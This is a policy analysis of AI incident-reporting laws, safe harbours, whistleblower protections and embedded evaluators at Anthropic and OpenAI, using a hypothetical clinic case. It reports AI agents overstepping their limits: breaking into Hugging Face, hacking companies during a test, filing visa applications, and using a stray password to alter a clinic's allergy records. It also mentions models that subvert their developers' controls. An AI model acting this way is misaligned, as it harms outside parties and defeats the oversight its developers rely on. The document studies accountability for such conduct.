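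Most of the incidents that companies never disclosed were already public, because the databases rely on media coverage. The undisclosed half is therefore not a measure of concealment. The legal test is also whether an incident matters to investors, and the loss of traffic to a few Turkish websites is tiny next to Alphabet's revenue. Allmendinger and colleagues treat these cases as missing disclosures, not as violations of the law.

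A match does not show candour either, because a company can warn that its AI might make mistakes without disclosing that it already has. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). This is better evidence that they are reluctant to admit specific failures, though many of the incidents were probably too small to require a report.

The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it.

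If that is right, expected liability influences what companies disclose, and the argument about time limits depends on this. But the study measured disclosures, not costs, so it can't confirm the explanation. For harms to society at large, the main obstacle is that usually no one has a claim, and a longer limitation period would not create one.

The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was a listed company. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

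## Incident-reporting duties and their effect on liability

A law requiring developers to report safety incidents could reveal facts recorded in their logs long before any claim expires. The laws in force in 2026 rarely had that effect. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that none of the year's AI breakouts had clearly met state reporting thresholds and that no federal law clearly required a report.

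### Four sets of rules

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and code of practice | US federal demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Discovering a critical safety incident | Concluding that one happened, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | An incident involving the company's models |
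| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The state's new AI office, DIGIT | EU AI Office | Federal officials, through a channel still under design |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Immediately |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | The Act's confidentiality rules apply | Not settled |
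| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specific to reporting |

SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has much the same design as the RAISE Act provisions quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The 24-hour warnings go to the police or another suitable authority. New York's duty to report covers every developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But the fine applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer would owe New York a report but would not risk that fine for withholding it.

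In Europe, the AI Act creates the duty to report incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. Developers that sign the code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) calls the code the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. Article 73 of the Act contains a separate duty for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems until at least December 2027.

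The federal demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. Hoefer reports that the task force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but their first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A developer that ignored the demand would therefore break no reporting law, though it might still fear displeasing officials.

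Changes since October have mostly added to the existing rules. On 17 November, New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, like the RAISE Act, takes effect at the start of 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline. A proposed second New York law would require independent audits (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). In Washington, the task force's vice chair described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026).

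A federal standard could replace California's. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document then counts as complying with California's reporting rules, even if California receives no report. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates SB 53, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on any developer that opted for it.

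### Near misses below the threshold

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. New York and Illinois define the threshold in essentially the same way, so their shorter reporting deadlines would have made no difference.

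SB 53 covers one kind of event even if nobody has been harmed. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) identifies this as deceptive behaviour by a model that subverts its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent uses a stray password to finish matching invoices and damages a clinic's records in the process, the incident probably doesn't qualify. The developer would have to conclude that the agent had deceived it and had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

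The European reporting threshold is less certain. Fischer and Presta note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the Hugging Face breach, although the European Commission's non-binding guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the breach despite this uncertainty.

The broadest definition appears in voluntary practices that three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in October for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not they affect an outsider. The guidance also covers events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an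 incident. The definition would fit the clinic's case fairly well, except that the billing company's agent was already in commercial use rather than in training or evaluation.

Congress could make some of this compulsory. Merken and Scarcella mention a federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A duty that broad would bring in many trivial reports, which officials would need to sort. But it would also cover near misses, where a warning can do the most good because the fault is known and has not yet hurt anyone.

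### Deadlines that start with discovery

SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If the law covered the altered allergy entries and the engineer first read the log in September 2027 instead of April, the deadline would move to late September or October, and if nobody ever read the log, no report would be due.

If two developers released equally faulty agents, the one with more staff searching its logs would therefore have more to report. It would also face more fines for missed deadlines, more bad publicity and more questions from regulators. Such a deadline also would not have made Anthropic notice the false police tip any sooner.

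New York's wording partly closes this gap. The 72 hours can start once the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a manager can't delay the report by avoiding a formal conclusion. But the 72 hours still don't start until someone at the developer learns those facts.

American consumer-product regulations, which applied to the coffee pots, go further and treat a company as knowing what it would have known if it had exercised reasonable care. A similar rule for AI would start the 15 days when a careful developer would have found the incident. It would be hard to decide what a careful developer reads. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for one of its reviews, and a court would have to decide whether a smaller company should have searched as many, how often it should have searched, and what tools it should have used.

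Lawmakers could instead require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records. The AI Act requires companies to keep some logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for a compromise that builds up slowly. Six months would not help the clinic either, because the log entry from March 2027 could be deleted that September, almost three years before the audit.

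Prosecutors may give AI companies another reason to look for safety incidents. In December 2026, the US Justice Department issued guidance on how it will judge these companies' compliance programmes, and officials highlighted real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance matters most to companies that think prosecutors might investigate them.

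### Reports that victims never see

On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name the people affected, and the reporting section does not require the developer or the state to warn them. Officials may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the people affected are not among the listed recipients.

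The developer also doesn't have to update the report. Under SB 53, it "may" file an amended report if it learns more. If the developer first believed that the agent had altered 40 entries and later counted 400, the reporting section would not require a correction. The European code, by contrast, calls for interim and final reports.

There are good reasons not to publish everything about an incident. A detailed description of how an agent got into a database could help someone else do it, and SB 53 requires officials to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on. But these are much weaker reasons for not telling a clinic that 400 of its allergy entries are wrong.

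The public summaries will not fill the gap. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it may be very short if no breakout has clearly met the threshold. Better cooperation between states would not inform victims such as the clinic either. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes securely sharing confidential reports through an existing financial-regulatory platform, which would only inform more officials.

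Members of the public can file reports themselves through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. This helps when an outsider sees an AI agent causing harm, but a clinic that blames its receptionist for something an agent did won't know there is an AI incident to report.

Data-breach laws offer an alternative model because they require companies to notify the people whose information was exposed. If an AI law had a similar clause, the clinic would learn of its claim while there was still time to bring it, and could correct the entries before a patient took the wrong drug.

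### Reports as evidence

If the clinic does find out and sues, it could probably use the developer's report at trial. The hearsay rule excludes many out-of-court statements from American trials, but it does not generally stop a claimant from using the defendant's own statements against it. SB 53's reporting section exempts reports from public records requests but does not bar their use in court, so the clinic could demand the developer's copy once the lawsuit had begun.

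Even a short report might be damaging. To explain why an incident qualifies, a developer might have to write that it lost control of its model and that somebody was injured as a result. The developer would then come close to conceding causation, which is often the hardest thing for a victim of an AI system to prove. It could say that its report was preliminary, but its lawyers would prefer not to have to make that argument.

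Internal investigations usually reveal more. The federal guidance recommends root-cause analysis and after-action reports, which may describe what engineers knew and which safeguards were inadequate. Developers will want to protect these documents with *legal privilege*, the right to withhold certain communications and documents from an opponent in court.

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The engineer's email asking a company lawyer about the clinic would probably be privileged, but attaching her log entry of 12 April would not make the entry privileged.

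A related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. In 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank had not shown that the report would have looked substantially different without the threat of lawsuits. Reporting laws could make this protection harder to claim, because a developer that has to investigate to file a report can't easily argue that it investigated only because it expected a lawsuit.

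Companies respond to the risk of liability by putting lawyers in charge of incident investigations. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people who work on cyber incidents. It reports that lawyers often restricted who could see the findings, and sometimes asked the investigators not to write a final report. The engineers who need to repair the system may then never read the best account of how it failed.

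*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from closed medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. This supports the idea that information is easier to share once liability is settled, though the lessons arrive late.

### When a report contradicts a public statement

A truthful report can create a second kind of liability if the company has told the public something different. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) give the example of Cruise in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. Investors sued Cruise and General Motors in December 2023, alleging that the companies had misled the market about Cruise's technology and the accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

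Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact. In March 2025 the judge compared this with the regulatory record and let key claims proceed, finding the discrepancy large enough for the investors to allege both that the company's statements were false and that it had the required state of mind. The judge was ruling on the complaint and did not decide whether Cruise had deceived anyone.

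The wording of the statements also mattered. Cruise's executives had described its cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4" autonomy. The judge threw out the claims over "fully driverless" because investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4" has a technical definition, so the court could test whether it was true. An AI company that announces it has had no "critical safety incidents" would be making a similarly testable statement.

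A developer that intends to be open can give investors and regulators the same account. One that would rather say little in public has a reason to say little to regulators too, because investors could compare a detailed report with its public statements. New York's law limits this temptation by prohibiting materially false or misleading incident reports, but a report can contain little detail without being misleading.

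Connecticut's S.B. 5 instead requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues warn that plaintiffs could use these summaries to show what managers knew. That would weaken the defence that an engineer closed the ticket and nobody senior saw it. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risks, which are far larger than the clinic's.

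### The GovAI proposals

Two of the first official responses to AI incidents in 2026 targeted companies that had reported them. Anthropic itself told the US government that a test model had submitted visa applications, and that incident prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

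The Hugging Face breach was already public, and both responses may have been justified, but other developers will have noticed them. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Kara's brief for GovAI aims to make reporting harder for companies to avoid and less risky for them. It recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, including near misses. Europe's rules don't require outside investigations. The voluntary investigations into the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but Kara argues that their limited scope left important questions open.

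The brief also recommends that regulators specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution of agents, so that outsiders can tell whose agent did something. The clinic could then trace the altered entries to the developer without the developer's help, which would mean a higher detection rate in the earlier model. Better records would also raise that rate if investigators were allowed to read them.

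Kara proposes piloting *safe harbours*, which reduce or exclude liability for developers that meet certain conditions, to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot seems appropriate because nobody has yet measured how AI developers respond to safe harbours. The last recommendation is that developers should have to plan repairs, regulators should check whether they made them, and the lessons should reach the rest of the industry.

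### How aviation treats those who report

Aviation has combined mandatory reporting with lenient treatment for decades. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can also report lesser problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes their names.

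A pilot who files a report with NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional rule violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA's role is important because it does not regulate pilots and cannot punish them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a similar division for AI, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and voluntary reporting to an anonymised database at NIST.

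European law requires aviation workers to report many events that hurt nobody, generally within 72 hours, and restricts punishment for honest mistakes they report. This protection does not cover people who acted wilfully or showed severe disregard for an obvious risk.

These systems mainly protect individuals, whereas an AI developer is a company that may have profited from the carelessness it reports. The US Federal Aviation Administration's voluntary disclosure programme for airlines is a closer comparison. The agency generally forgoes a fine if the airline reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and makes a lasting repair.

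Aviation's practice of removing names from incident reports would be difficult to copy for AI. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a report with the name removed may still reveal whose model it concerns. Aviation regulators can also check the reports they receive against plane crashes, which are public whether or not anyone reports them, while a regulator of AI agents would often have only the developer's account.

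Aviation's leniency also leaves victims' claims largely intact. Federal law bars the use of the Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but passengers' families can still sue and prove the facts with other evidence.

### Conditions on a safe harbour

Critics can fairly object that a safe harbour excuses carelessness. A developer that expects forgiveness for anything it reports has less reason to test an agent properly before releasing it. The objection is more serious if the protection covers damages as well as fines, because the clinic would then go uncompensated in order to encourage the developer to report.

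Proposals differ on how much they would protect companies that report incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. On a narrow reading, this would prevent a report from worsening the developer's legal position but leave the developer liable for the incident itself.

A White House memo dated 7 December 2026 could go further. According to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, the memo gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and propose ways of easing liability, and it might shield a company from legal exposure arising from the incident itself. Companies would still be responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. The memo concerns threats that companies face, so it is unclear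 whether a developer could rely on it when its own agent was the intruder.

Conditions on the protection can answer much of the objection. The airline programme already requires that the violation be inadvertent, that the company report it before the regulator finds out, and that the company repair the cause. An AI version could also require the developer to preserve its logs and correct its report as it learns more, and could remove the protection if the developer misleads the regulator. IAPS also describes a scheme in which developers pay money in advance and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. A developer that hid an incident could then lose money even if nobody had been hurt, but only if someone discovered the incident.

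The most important condition for the clinic would be that the developer notifies the people affected and remains liable to them. The safe harbour would then reduce only what the developer owes the state, and a careless developer would still pay for the harm it caused. The reduction needed to change a developer's decision depends on how likely the developer is to be caught. Near misses are the easiest place to start because they leave no one to compensate, so forgiving the fine for a prompt report takes nothing away from victims.

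## Whistleblowers and outside assessors

A hidden incident is more likely to come to light if someone other than the developer's managers knows about it and can safely talk. That person could be an employee or contractor who has seen the logs or, since late 2026, one of the outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI have let into their offices. The higher chance of detection raises the expected cost of hiding an incident, even if the victim suspects nothing.

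### What the laws protect

In the invented incident, the most likely whistleblower is the engineer who read the log on 12 April 2027. Her protection depends on her job, what she reveals and whom she tells.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees, with the widest protection for those who handle the gravest risks | Employees and contractors, current or former | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers |
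| What | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act, and attempts to conceal them |
| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can act on it | Congress, federal authorities or the employer | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
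| Remedy | A lawsuit, attorney's fees and a possible court order while the case continues | Reinstatement and double back pay | Compensation, with the employer having to justify its treatment of the worker |

SB 53's list of recipients for whistleblower reports, which FindLaw reproduces, leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, although developers send their incident reports there. It also leaves out journalists and victims, so it would not cover a call from the engineer to the clinic.

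The law also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. A director accused in the report does not get the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. A manager who wanted to conceal the April log entry would therefore have to hide it from the board or persuade the board to help.

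The federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is not law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, and it was still in the Senate's health and labor committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Under the bill, a worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department did not act, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

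The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many areas of law. The AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself from August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has run an anonymous online channel for reporting them since November 2025. Under the directive, a worker may go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she has good reason to think the public is in imminent danger.

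### An engineer, a contractor and a former employee

In one version of the clinic incident, a backup restores the allergy entries before anyone reads the wrong ones. A safety engineer in California reports this near miss to the Attorney General, and her employer fires her.

She is probably among the employees SB 53 protects most broadly, since the Institute for Law & AI describes them as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. But she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke SB 53 or created a catastrophic danger. The law did not require the developer to report this near miss, so the developer did not break it by keeping quiet. The restored entries also fall far short of the law's threshold, which according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* is a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously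 injured. She could argue that the same agent might get into hundreds of hospitals, but a court might find that too speculative.

California's general whistleblower statute could protect her because it covers employees who tell a government agency about a suspected breach of any law, and an agent that entered a clinic's database with a stray password may have broken one. The federal bill would suit her better because it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health, even if they threaten fewer than 50 people. Under the EU directive, she would have to connect the near miss to a duty in the AI Act, such as the duty of providers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks.

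Now suppose the person who read the log was a contractor hired to review transcripts for the developer. SB 53 wouldn't protect her, because it is in a part of California law that covers only employees. The Institute for Law & AI adds that an employee's contract must be under California law, so an engineer employed by the same company in London may have no protection either. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes an advocate who had hoped for broad rules and complained that legislators had "winnowed" them down. The federal bill and the EU directive would both cover the contractor.

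The third person left the company in 2028 and signed a confidentiality agreement when she left. SB 53 bars developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from taking protected information to the authorities, so the agreement should not prevent her from going to the Attorney General. It is less clear whether she could use SB 53 against the company if it retaliated after she left, for instance by cancelling her shares. This is a realistic worry in the industry. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit terms put former employees' vested equity at risk, and OpenAI then released former employees from promises not to criticise it.

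The federal bill would prevent contracts from waiving a whistleblower's rights. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites the chilling effect of restrictive agreements as a main reason for the bill, which 22 groups had endorsed. But a clause that no court would enforce can still frighten somebody who hasn't asked a lawyer. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, therefore wants the bill to forbid employers from impeding reports in any way, as a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule already does. It also proposes protecting people who go public when official channels have failed, and letting a court intervene once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.

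The EU's whistleblower directive would protect the former employee most. It covers people whose jobs have ended, voids waivers of its protections, and excuses a breach of confidentiality if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing.

### Months to complain, years to pay

Workers often have much less time to challenge retaliation than victims have to sue the developer. Suppose the developer fires the engineer on 1 June 2027. These are the periods in some existing American laws, most of which would apply to her only if her report concerned the right subject:

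| Law | Time to complain of retaliation | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act | 30 days, to the Labor Department | 1 July 2027 |
| Aviation safety law | 90 days, to the Labor Department | End of August 2027 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for listed companies | 180 days from the retaliation or from learning of it, to the Labor Department | Late November 2027 |
| California, complaint to the Labor Commissioner | 1 year | June 2028 |
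| California, lawsuit | Probably 3 years | June 2030 |
| False Claims Act | 3 years, in court | June 2030 |
| Dodd-Frank Act, for reports to the SEC | 6 years, or 3 from learning the key facts if that is later, up to 10 | June 2033 or later |

The engineer probably has three years to sue over her dismissal under SB 53's whistleblower rules, because that is California's limit for liabilities created by statute. The Attorney General appears to have only one year to fine the developer over the unreported incident.

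The EU directive leaves the time limit to national law. A German worker generally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, and a French worker has a year.

A short time limit is easier to defend for an employee than for the clinic, because she normally knows at once that she has lost her job, though she may not be able to prove why. In the hypothetical incident, the clinic's audit in June 2030 is the best confirmation of her account, but under a 180-day limit her claim would have expired two and a half years earlier. Under a two-year discovery rule, the clinic could still sue until June 2032 and might well call her as a witness.

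### Suits for a reward

Protection from retaliation at best puts a whistleblower back where she was before she reported. The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the US government, goes further by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

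The Act's time limit is also unusually generous. A suit must be filed within six years of the violation, or within three years of when the responsible federal official knew or should have known the facts, whichever is later, but never more than ten years after the violation. In *Cochise Consultancy v. United States ex rel. Hunt* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower can use the three-year rule even if the government does not join the case, and that the whistleblower's knowledge does not start the three years.

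Suppose the developer sells its agent to a federal hospital system in June 2027 and, to get paid, falsely certifies that it knows of no incident like the clinic's. An employee could sue until June 2033. If the responsible official first learned the facts in June 2032, the deadline would move to June 2035. Congress wrote into the statute the sort of discovery rule for the government that the Court refused to invent in *Gabelli*, and gave it an outer limit.

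If the developer had no federal customer, though, the employee would struggle to find a false claim. Jeffrey Simoneaux, who worked at a DuPont plant in Louisiana, alleged that the company had hidden gas leaks it should have reported to the Environmental Protection Agency, and so avoided paying penalties to the government. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit rejected the theory, because a company does not owe a penalty that the agency could impose but has not. A developer that ignored an AI reporting law could make the same defence.

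Shapira and Zingales, who reconstructed DuPont's decision to keep releasing PFOA, propose extending reward suits to environmental law. The DuPont employees who collected tap water in 1984 would then have had a financial reason to tell somebody. Legislators could copy the idea for AI, but they would have to decide what the reward is a share of. A reward of 15% to 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $150,000 to $300,000. Many engineers at AI companies earn more than that in a year and would be risking their careers to get it. A near miss causes no loss from which to calculate a reward, so the reward for reporting one would have to be a fixed sum or a share of a larger fine.

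### Whether rewards and protection work

Employees are an important source of information about fraud even without rewards. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

In health care, where the government is a major customer and lawsuits that reward whistleblowers are common, employees revealed 41% of the detected frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers argue that money explains the gap, but health care differs in other ways too, and employees could reveal a larger share of detected frauds without more frauds coming out in total. The study also found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said the company had fired them,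 pushed them out or substantially changed their job.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) is a better test of the rewards themselves. Federal appeals courts have at different times made it easier or harder to collect a reward under the False Claims Act, and the paper compares what happened in their regions afterwards. Stronger incentives led to more suits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. If the stronger incentives had mainly attracted people with weak cases, those shares should have fallen.

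Wilde (2017) studied whether whistleblowing deters misconduct, using retaliation complaints that employees of listed companies had filed with the Labor Department. Compared with similar companies, those with a complaint misreported their finances less and became less aggressive about avoiding tax for at least two years afterward. Managers may have changed their behavior because they feared another whistleblower. Auditors and regulators may also have started watching these companies more closely, which would produce the same result.

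None of this research concerns AI incidents. Fraud leaves accounts that an investigator can check, and an employee who reports it rarely has to explain why it is dangerous. The engineer with the log entry would have to report the incident and explain why it was dangerous, and the people she convinced would still need to obtain the log.

### False alarms and leaks

Rewards and protection could produce mistaken or malicious reports, since an engineer may misread a log or hold a grudge. The laws compared above require a reasonable belief, so they protect honest mistakes. An honest mistake can still start an expensive investigation, which at a frontier developer may involve hundreds of millions of transcripts. The results on reward suits suggest this problem is manageable for fraud. But AI regulators have fewer experts than the Justice Department has lawyers, so many doubtful reports might hurt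 them more.

A particular risk with AI is that a whistleblower may spread something dangerous, such as the method an agent used to break into a database, or give a competitor valuable research. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

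Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and both descriptions could fit the same conduct. SB 53 would do little to settle such a dispute, because it protects employees who disclose to an official or a manager, but not those who disclose to outside researchers.

Confidential channels reduce the danger of leaks. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act files the complaint under seal, so neither the public nor the defendant sees it for at least 60 days, and courts often extend the seal much longer. This is safer than giving the logs to a newspaper but worse for the clinic, whose own limitation period may be running while the government investigates in secret.

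Companies also complain that rewards tempt employees to skip the internal channels that could fix a problem fastest. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Those companies may simply have been better run, but the result gives a developer little reason to fear a large number of internal reports. To preserve internal channels, the SEC's reward programme gives an employee who reports internally 120 days to approach the SEC without losing her place in the queue, though that would be far too long if an AI agent were still loose in other people's systems.

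### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside assessor's career does not depend on the developer the way an employee's does. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a resident team of evaluators "employee-like access" to verify its safety practices and "report incidents". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which does not specify who would receive those reports.

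Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. It began this arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within those categories.

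METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal that the redactions existed. Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the older terms for that review let the company block publication altogether. But the review was based only on the company's internal report, so there was less to remove.

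METR has been willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Gyges is unconvinced that METR can be a real check, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination, but bank examiners have legal authority. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators like METR.

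OpenAI announced its version on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for models that try to subvert their developer's controls.
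- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week unpaid review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's monitors may have missed.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

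The details come partly from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the promise unmet. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may reveal the refusal.

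For concealed incidents, the limits on assessors' conversations with employees may matter more than the redactions. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive discussion. An engineer outside that list could not discuss the April log entry with Apollo without her employer knowing. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who exposed the German wiki incident, pointed out that assessors also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

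The assessors might also never see the log entry. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. That would cover something like the Hugging Face breach, but the agent in the clinic's database was working for a paying customer.

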